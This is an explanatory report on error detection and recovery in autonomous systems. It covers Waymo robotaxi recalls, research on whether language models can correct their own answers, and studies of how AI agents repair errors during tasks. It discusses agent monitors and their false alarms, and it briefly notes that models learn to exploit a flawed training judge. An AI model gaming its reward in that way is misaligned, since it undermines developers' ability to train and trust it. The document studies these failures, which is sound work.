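An F-16 incident in May 2016 shows why automatic switching matters. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed the student three times to recover. The automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

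Handing over to a person can work well when there is more time, as it did when taxonomists checked the insects that a classifier had rejected. But the handover can still come too late, and Pan and colleagues list late escalation as one of the ways an agent can fail even when each of its outputs looks plausible.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or in medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Each system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system itself or in its environment. Under the article, developers may achieve robustness through technical redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans".

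Article 15 uses the word "may", so it doesn't make a fallback compulsory in every case. It also doesn't set a maximum switching time or require a backup to be independent of the main system. A developer could install a backup that fails in the same situations as the main system and still have a form of redundancy, though whether the system was resilient enough could be disputed. Cars and aircraft come under separate EU product rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

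The duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

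## Robotaxis in unexpected road conditions

A robotaxi has no driver to take over when it meets conditions it can't handle, so the car has to find a safe option itself or ask someone elsewhere for help. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, provides over half a million robotaxi trips a week in the United States. Between December 2025 and November 2026, its cars stalled in a power cut, drove into flood water and entered closed freeway lanes. In some incidents the car failed to detect the hazard. In others the car detected it but responded badly, or the same behaviour returned after Waymo had fixed it.

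### Where a robotaxi may drive and how it should stop

A car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its driving system was built for. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day limits in it, along with the presence or absence of particular road or traffic features. The operator can enforce some of these limits in advance by leaving a road off the car's map. The car has to detect others during the trip, because a street inside the domain can flood or close while the car is on it.

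A minimal risk condition is the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't finish its trip. The engineering standard SAE J3016 describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The car may pull off the road to reach it, but stopping in its lane can also qualify.

If a manufacturer finds a safety defect, it must report it to NHTSA and recall the affected vehicles. Waymo can usually carry out a recall by updating its software or restricting where its cars drive. The table lists Waymo's recalls in this period.

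| Filed | Behaviour | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Moving off while a school bus still showed its stop signals | 3,067 | Software update, which NHTSA is now investigating |
| April 2026 | Driving into flood water on faster roads | 3,791 | Restrictions on where and when cars drive, while Waymo developed a final remedy |
| June 2026 | Driving into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update, followed by more incidents |
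| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; no final remedy by 30 November |
| November 2026 | Moving off after losing sight of a police officer's signal | 4,488 | Software update |

The vehicle counts include every car with the affected software, whether or not it ever malfunctioned. They are large because Waymo's cars run the same software and therefore have the same defects.

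### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Stanford CIS quotes the explanation Waymo published three days later. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a "confirmation check" from remote staff first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the staff fell behind, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

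Such a backlog can build up quickly. For example, if the staff can answer ten requests a minute and a power cut raises the number they receive from three a minute to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 15 minutes. Requesting help is cautious for any single car, but the arrangement works only if the cars don't all need help at the same time. The actual power cut may also have weakened the link to the staff, since it knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

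Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. The shortage of answers was certainly a management problem, but the software determined when a car asked for help and where it waited, so a better rule for waiting could have reduced the harm. The drone planner described earlier also had no specified action if an answer didn't arrive in time.

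The stopped cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the operator handles each car separately. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a republished news report, says that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars and that one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes. I found no official source for either number.

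Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company also began an update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators need to set rules for how operators use remote assistance.

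### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that the flood swept the car away.

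In this case, detection worked at least well enough to justify stopping. Slowing down, which helps in fog, doesn't make deep water safe to enter. The car had to stop before reaching the water, while it was still in its "recoverable set", a term from the Simplex architecture.

Even a small chance of deep water can justify stopping. Suppose an unnecessary stop does 1 unit of harm, counting the delay and the risk of a rear-end collision, while driving into deep water does 500. Stopping is then better if the chance that the water is too deep exceeds about 1 in 500. The recall report doesn't include the car's estimate of that chance or the reason the car kept going.

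On the day of the incident in April, Waymo narrowed its operational design domain, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. This does not require the car to handle floods better, but it protects only against floods that Waymo anticipates. The restrictions were apparently not enough. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

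### Stopping correctly, then moving off

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus incidents began with a software change. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this problem until the new predictions activated it at the wrong time, so testing the new prediction method alone might not have revealed the problem.

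Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025 and reported no collisions from the behaviour. A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after that date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements could be true if later improvements solved a problem that remained after the first update. But the period without citations includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

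One of the November recalls concerns a similar error. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, which happened on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A human driver would normally assume that the order to stop still applied. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November to correct the error.

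In both cases the car recognised the situation and responded correctly at first, so it would have passed a test that ended once it had stopped.

### Construction zones and the June repair

Waymo's cars entered freeway construction zones at least 13 times in the spring of 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents:

- On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.
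- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

Waymo says that in the second group, the cars may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards (a fault in choosing a response), failed to recognise the construction zone (a fault in detection), or both.

The software update addressed both. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It updated the cars between 16 and 29 June. The recall report says freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the resumption to July.

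The problem came back in the autumn. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's November recall report records eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that in a traffic break, police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic while crews clear debris or an accident ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. There are no signs or road markings for this situation, and Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California,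 but still slowed down and stayed behind the police.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The DMV said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Waymo then also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets, and on 19 November it filed the closed-lane recall. As of 30 November, it was still working on a final remedy.

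The June repair didn't solve the problem, but it may have reduced it. Waymo reported 13 incidents in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Its freeway service had expanded by then, including to Austin in September, so incidents per freeway mile may have fallen. The two counts may also use different definitions of an incident. Measuring the repair's effect would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered in each period and how many they handled correctly.

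### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo defends itself mainly by citing its overall safety record. In June 2026 it claimed that its cars had 92% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes with pedestrians. By November, Rivers reported 95% fewer serious crashes. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* gives the pedestrian claim as "13 times safer", based on 170 million miles of driverless travel. This matches the 92% figure, which means about one crash for every 12.5 among human drivers.

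These comparisons aren't independent, because Waymo published them and based them on its own mileage data and its own estimate of how often human drivers would crash in similar conditions. A journalists' analysis of federal data, reported in the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, although accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. The falling rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how Waymo compares with human drivers.

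Even if the claims are correct, they are weak evidence of how the cars handle rare situations. At half a million trips a week, Waymo's cars made about 2.6 million trips between 1 October and 6 November, so the eight closed-lane incidents amount to roughly one per 330,000 trips. But most of those trips probably never came near a closed lane. The cars would have entered 8% of the closures they encountered if there were 100, or 0.08% if there were 10,000.

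Waymo says that neither the encounters on US 101 nor the 11 incidents in the November recall involved injuries or collisions. This is weak evidence that entering a closed lane is safe. If one entry in ten led to a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 independent entries would still be 0.9¹¹, or 31%.

### What incident reports can show

Incident reports can establish what a car did and whether it did it again after a repair, but they are much less useful for working out why. If a car drives between two cones into a closed lane, it may not have detected the cones. Its software may instead have estimated a 30% chance of a closure when it required 50% before reacting. Or the car may have recognised the closure but swerved to avoid a slow lorry. A witness would see the same thing in all three cases, but the first calls for better detection, the second for a lower threshold and the third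 for different priorities.

The car's internal records could distinguish these explanations if they included what it detected, how confident it was, which other actions it considered and when it asked for help. Waymo has this information, but the public mostly gets the company's summary of it. The summary of the flood incident establishes that the car detected the danger, but the "and/or" in the recall report makes it unclear whether the failure in the May construction zones was in detection, response or both.

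Reports also leave out the closures that cars avoided and the times they stopped for a harmless puddle, so an outsider can't calculate a detector's detection rate or false-alarm rate. Near misses, which Dietterich wants software to detect, may go unreported if nobody outside the company sees them. Waymo found the first known school-bus incident through its own monitoring, and police had not issued a citation for it.

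## Whether language models can correct their own answers

A language model that rereads its own answer has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training, whereas Waymo learns about its cars' mistakes from the cars' records, the police and regulators. Developers still often ask models to do this, with a prompt like "check your answer and fix any mistakes".

Self-correction here means that a model revises its answer without new information from outside. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction. It excludes cases where a program runs the model's code and returns an error message, or a teacher marks the third step of a proof as wrong. Models often fix their answers in those cases, but that doesn't show they could have found the mistake alone.

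### The break-even condition

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. It then revises its answers, correcting 20% of the 30 wrong ones and spoiling 10% of the 70 right ones. It gains six right answers and loses seven, so accuracy falls to 69%, even though it corrected wrong answers at twice the rate it spoiled right ones.

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the result:

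change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − ah

This is positive only if

r/h > a/(1 − a)

Let r be the share of a model's wrong answers that it corrects on review, and h the share of its right answers that it changes to wrong ones. For review to raise accuracy, r must be more than 2.3 times h if the model starts at 70% accuracy, more than 9 times h at 90%, and more than 99 times h at 99%. A more accurate model therefore has to be much more selective about which answers it changes.

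The condition is equivalent to a < r/(r + h), so with the rates above, revision helps only models that start below 66.7% accuracy. If the rates stayed the same in every round, repeated revision would move accuracy towards 66.7%. The first round would raise a model from 50% to 55% and lower another from 90% to 83%.

To correct an answer, a model has to flag it as possibly wrong and then find a better one. If it flags half of its wrong answers and replaces 40% of those with right ones, it corrects 20% of its wrong answers (r = 20%). *AhaPro* (2026) identifies two ways the second step can fail. The model may find no better hypothesis, or it may find one and not adopt it. On yes/no questions the second step is trivial, because changing a wrong answer always gives the right one.

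### Why the early successes didn't hold up

Several papers from 2023 reported that prompting a model to review its work improved its reasoning. Huang and colleagues repeated some of these experiments. They asked each model to answer a question, look for problems in its answer, and answer again. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and on multiple-choice questions about common sense.

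| Model and test | First answer | After one round | After two rounds | If revision stops at a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

In the last column, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revision as soon as they matched. Two of the earlier papers had used this procedure. It makes h zero, so accuracy can't fall, but it also reveals that the last answer was wrong whenever the model is asked to try again. The common-sense questions have five options each, so a program using only this hint and picking at random from the remaining options, twice if necessary, would fix half of GPT-3.5's errors and reach about 88%. GPT-3.5's 89.7% is therefore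 almost no evidence that it could recognise its mistakes.

Without the hint, GPT-3.5 did far worse on these questions. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options often look relevant too, so prompting the model to look for problems pushes it towards a different option.

Huang and colleagues found two other faults in earlier work. In one method, several copies of a model debate their answers. Its developers had compared it with a baseline that used fewer responses. When both used nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while taking the most common answer scored 88.2%. Another method, Self-Refine, gave the model clearer instructions for the revision than for the first attempt. On a task of writing text that includes a list of given concepts, Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt. The first attempt then scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score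 to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and reached a similar conclusion. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks, except in tasks unusually well suited to self-correction, such as questions whose answer is a list that the model can check item by item. They traced the difficulty to the feedback step, in which the model has to say what is wrong.

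They also require that, for a comparison to be fair, the first answer must already make full use of all available resources. A system that uses a search engine only when revising doesn't meet this standard, because it could have searched before answering.

### Rewarding improvement

These results came from models not trained to revise. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that training a model on examples of good revisions mostly fails to teach it to correct itself. The base model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right at first and 41.4% after revision. After training to imitate its own successful corrections, it still fell from 55.4% to 41.2%. When the training data also included right answers left unchanged, the model stopped correcting anything, so it scored 55.0% both times.

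Distribution shift was part of the problem. One trained model got better at correcting a fixed collection of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this by training on the model's current answers, but the model can earn full reward either by improving its second answer or by giving the best possible first answer and never changing it. Training tends to produce the latter.

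Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, makes the second strategy less attractive. In its first stage, the model earns rewards for right second answers, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In its second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also gets a bonus for progress:

reward for the second answer = R₂ + α(R₂ − R₁)

R₁ and R₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With α = 2, correcting a wrong answer scores 3, keeping a right one scores 1, keeping a wrong one scores 0, and changing a right one to a wrong one scores −2.

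After this training, the model got 60.0% of problems right at first and 64.4% after revision, a gain of 4.4 percentage points, whereas revision had previously lowered its accuracy by 11.2 points. Nearly all of this improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, which the model did on 1.4% of all problems instead of 15.8%. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. On programming tasks the gain from revision was larger, at 12.2 points, and the model also corrected many more wrong answers.

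### Backtracking before the final answer

Reasoning models can revise their work before they answer, while they write out their reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers and the right format. The model began to check its steps and try alternatives, although neither was directly rewarded. Its score on the AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), phrases such as "wait" and "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders.

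The same training does not teach every model to correct its own answers. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models on Countdown, a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B ended at about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B at 30%.

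Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked, abandoning an approach when it detected an error. Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that sometimes appears in successful attempts, so it had little to strengthen in Llama. When Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on worked examples that included backtracking, and then applied reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen. The examples worked just as well when all their final answers were wrong, whereas filler text of the same length gave almost no benefit. The improvement therefore came from learning to search rather than from producing longer text. The experiment covers only two small models and a game whose solutions can be checked with a line of arithmetic.

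### A model's own errors and other people's

A model that fails to correct an error may not know better, or may know better and not use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The blind spot is

1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

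If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the mistake and 28% of the time when it seems to have made the mistake itself, its blind spot is 65%.

Language models often fail to correct errors in their own output, even when they can correct the same errors in a user's message. Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and found that it averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It appeared even with errors like "1 + 1 = 3", which all the models could surely have corrected. In reasoning models it was small and sometimes negative. Tsui traces the difference to training data. The typical answer in ordinary collections of example answers contains no words like "wait" or "however", while the typical answer in collections written by reasoning models contains dozens. Further training on 5,306 examples of reasoning reduced one model's blind spot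 by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training.

This is good evidence that some models can correct errors that they normally leave alone, but its practical importance is less clear. Tsui planted the errors, and when models saw their own natural errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The tests also always start from an error, so they measure r and not h. A "Wait" that helps models correct wrong answers might also make them change right ones.

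### Second looks in 2026

Zhang measured both rates in 29 open models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from given correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The table compares r/h with the ratio needed to break even in five of these settings. The last three rows are for reasoning models.

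| Model and task | First accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | r/h | Needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64.2% | 26.5% | 3.4% | 7.8 | 1.8 | +7.3 |
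| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |

The smaller Llama model revised much less selectively than the larger one but gained far more, because it had few right answers to lose. Its initial accuracy was unusually low for this model, so much of the gain may come from a poor first attempt, as with Self-Refine. Phi-4 was slightly more selective on GSM8K than on Corr2Cause, but not enough to offset its higher starting accuracy, and it lost four answers overall. That loss is well within chance, and a length limit cut off the model's working on about half of the first attempts.

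The wording of the revision prompt also affects accuracy. Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models with BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while pushing the models harder to change their answers turned more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

A developer could instead train a small program to decide, from the first answer, whether to ask for a revision. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BoolQ from 80.8% to 86.0%, whereas revising every answer lowered it to 72.3%. But on Corr2Cause, a similar program for another model blocked every useful revision, leaving accuracy at 56.1%. Revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because the surviving records don't show that the programs were always tested on fresh questions.

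### Where checking is easier than solving

The case for self-correction rests on the assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of this assumption. One of its tasks is satisfiability (SAT), where the assumption clearly holds. A solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula is true. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations, but checking one only requires reading through the clauses.

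The other tasks in the table are a collection of hard reasoning problems, split by answer format, and expert-level multiple-choice questions. "Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three rows and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last.

| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5, before and after | Gemini Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6%, 93.6% | 97.0%, 100% |
| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8%, 31.9% | 80.9%, 82.3% |
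| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0%, 34.5% | 84.0%, 85.1% |
| Expert questions | 11.0%, 13.5% | 34.2%, 35.4% |

On SAT, neither model changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the expert questions, Gemini corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy rose only because so few of its original answers were right. Within the hard reasoning collection, revision helped more on tasks that two other language models had rated as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65).

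In the study by Stav and colleagues, revision improved the pooled results of five models on every benchmark, which is more favourable than the 2023 findings. But they didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Neither they nor Zhang tested the newest frontier models.

Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing one, even in SAT. If a model's answer is that no combination works, there is no known quick way to confirm this in general. For a fact such as a person's birthday, rechecking draws on the same memory that produced the first answer. Where a task has no definite right answer, a model may have no standard for deciding when to stop revising. For example, in Codenames, a game of giving one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

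Tasks like these are also hard to train for. SCoRe and R1-Zero both relied on automatic checks of the final answer. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning, because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes during large-scale training. DeepSeek had no alternative for general helpfulness, but it used the judge's scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, since longer use risked the same problem. SCoRe's bonus would make a flawed judge more harmful. If the judge scored a confident wrong answer higher than a cautious right one, the model would earn extra reward for switching from the right answer to the wrong one.

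Models that learn to reconsider their answers on checkable tasks may still do so on other tasks. Over 98% of the examples in Tsui's training experiment had nothing to do with mathematics, yet training on them reduced the blind spot on mathematical errors. But all of those errors had a definite correction. With a legal opinion or a business plan, a model could make more changes without improving the answer. Developers can split such an answer into claims that a search, a calculation or a person can confirm, which adds the outside information that self-correction lacks.

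## How AI agents recover from errors during a task

An AI agent receives outside information as it works, unlike a language model rereading its own answer. When an agent clicks a link or queries a database, the result often shows whether the step had the intended effect. But a task with many steps has many chances for error, and an early mistake can ruin every later step that depends on it.

### Why recovery matters more as tasks get longer

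Suppose an agent makes an error on a share e of its steps and repairs a share ρ of those errors. If every unrepaired error is fatal, the chance of completing a task of n steps is

(1 − e(1 − ρ))ⁿ

The table gives this chance for an error rate of 1% per step.

| Steps | No errors repaired | 54.8% repaired | 90% repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 1% | 37% |

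Repairing errors makes little difference to an agent's chance of success over 10 steps, but a large difference over 100. An agent that repairs nine in ten of its errors can take about ten times as many steps as one that repairs none and still have the same chance of success.

The calculation assumes that steps are independent, so an error or repair at one step doesn't change the chance of either at another. It also assumes that all tasks have the same error rate. If half of the tasks had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 2% per step, average success over 100 steps without repairs would be 57% instead of 37%.

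### How often agents repair their own errors

The 54.8% figure comes from *When to Intervene?* by Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), who studied 1,259 traces (step-by-step records of an agent's run) and found 1,403 errors. The agents repaired 725 of these without help. In one trace, an agent looking up flights typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It recognised the problem at the next step and reopened the airline's page three steps later.

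Agents repaired 54.8% of errors on a set of desktop tasks, which included some browsing, and 32.8% on a separate set of Web tasks. The median repair took two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the Web tasks, but the longest took 78 and 48. Agents usually recognised an error within about one step, but the time they took to correct it varied much more.

The lower rate on Web tasks doesn't show that websites make recovery harder, because those traces came from a different agent program running a different model, GPT-5. The traces also lacked screenshots, so some repairs may have been impossible to confirm.

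The desktop tasks allow a fairer comparison between models. The study's counts give these figures:

| Model | Errors per run | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Kimi K2.5 made fewer errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but repaired a smaller share of them, so the two left about the same number unrepaired. All these models are older than the current generation. The share of errors repaired was about 20 percentage points higher for the later Claude model than for the earlier one, so current models may repair even more.

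Among the 727 runs with at least one error, agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Agents can therefore succeed despite an unrepaired error, contrary to the formula's assumption, and can fail even after repairing every recorded error. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of repairs if runs with few errors had easier tasks. At a repair rate of 54.8%, agents have a 54.8% chance of repairing every error when a run has one, but only a 9% chance when it has four. The runs with partial repairs all had at least two errors, which may be why they did no better than the runs with no repairs.

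The study also provides evidence about whether repairs are independent of one another. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Alternatively, some types of error may be easy to repair every time. The study counts an error that returns after a repair as a new one, so easy types that keep returning would account for many of the later errors of the same type.

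Agents repair many errors within a few steps, so intervening immediately may be unnecessary. Duan and colleagues trained a program to predict, when an error occurs, whether the agent will repair it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the program flagged about 75 of every 100 errors that the agent would leave unrepaired, along with about 33 that it would have repaired anyway. The researchers didn't intervene, so the study doesn't show whether helping the agent with the flagged errors would have let it complete more tasks.

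### Deterministic checks and behavioural monitors

If an agent doesn't repair an error itself, a separate program may be able to detect it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared two kinds of detector on the same runs, in which an agent used its tools to collect figures and reported a total.

One behavioural monitor was trained only on normal runs. It uses the agent's text, the agent's certainty about its words and a record of the agent's actions to predict what the next step will look like. It then tracks its prediction errors with a cumulative sum (CUSUM), which drift monitors can also use.

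The other detector was a set of deterministic checks, which are ordinary programs with no training and no threshold. One check recalculates the total from the figures the agent's tools returned. Another, the coverage check, confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. A third, tested separately, verifies that each tool result has a format the tool can produce.

The table shows the results at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and the agent's normal setting was 0.2.

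| | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught by the check on totals | 60% | 65% |
| Failures caught with the coverage check added | 96% | 96% |
| Failures caught by the monitor | 54% | 40% |
| False alarms from the checks | 0 of 63 | 0 of 38 |
| False alarms from the monitor | 11 of 63 | 6 of 38 |

At the normal temperature, the monitor caught nearly as many failures as the check on totals, but it raised false alarms on 17% of the correct runs. With the coverage check added, the checks caught far more failures than the monitor and raised far fewer false alarms.

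Dubey wrote the checks after inspecting failures from the normal-temperature runs, so the checks could have looked better than they are. On 120 new runs, the same checks caught 54% of failures, or 93% with coverage, and raised no false alarms on 64 correct runs. Zero false alarms in 127 runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of just over 2%.

The checks have an advantage over the monitor because they test whether the answer follows from the evidence. The monitor tests whether the agent is behaving as usual, and an agent can add up figures wrongly without doing anything unusual. The monitor's accuracy also depends on which system it was calibrated on. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another, it raised alarms on 75% of normal runs, and its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

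But the checks work only where a developer can specify what a correct run must contain. All three would accept a wrong figure if a tool had returned it in the right format. The monitor detected many cases of repeated actions and sudden changes of goal, where there may be no total for a check to recalculate. A developer could run the checks wherever they apply and use the monitor elsewhere.

### Whether agents are becoming more reliable

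Detection and repair matter less if newer agents fail less often, or at least fail in ways people can anticipate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this with twelve metrics in four groups. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the Web, and τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the others.

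| Dimension | What the metrics compare | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and costs over five runs of the same task | Outcomes varied in all models; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Accuracy with tool faults, changed data formats or reworded instructions, against normal accuracy | Most models scored near the maximum on the first two but differed widely on rewording |
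| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence against its success, using calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | Calibration improved in newer models; discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
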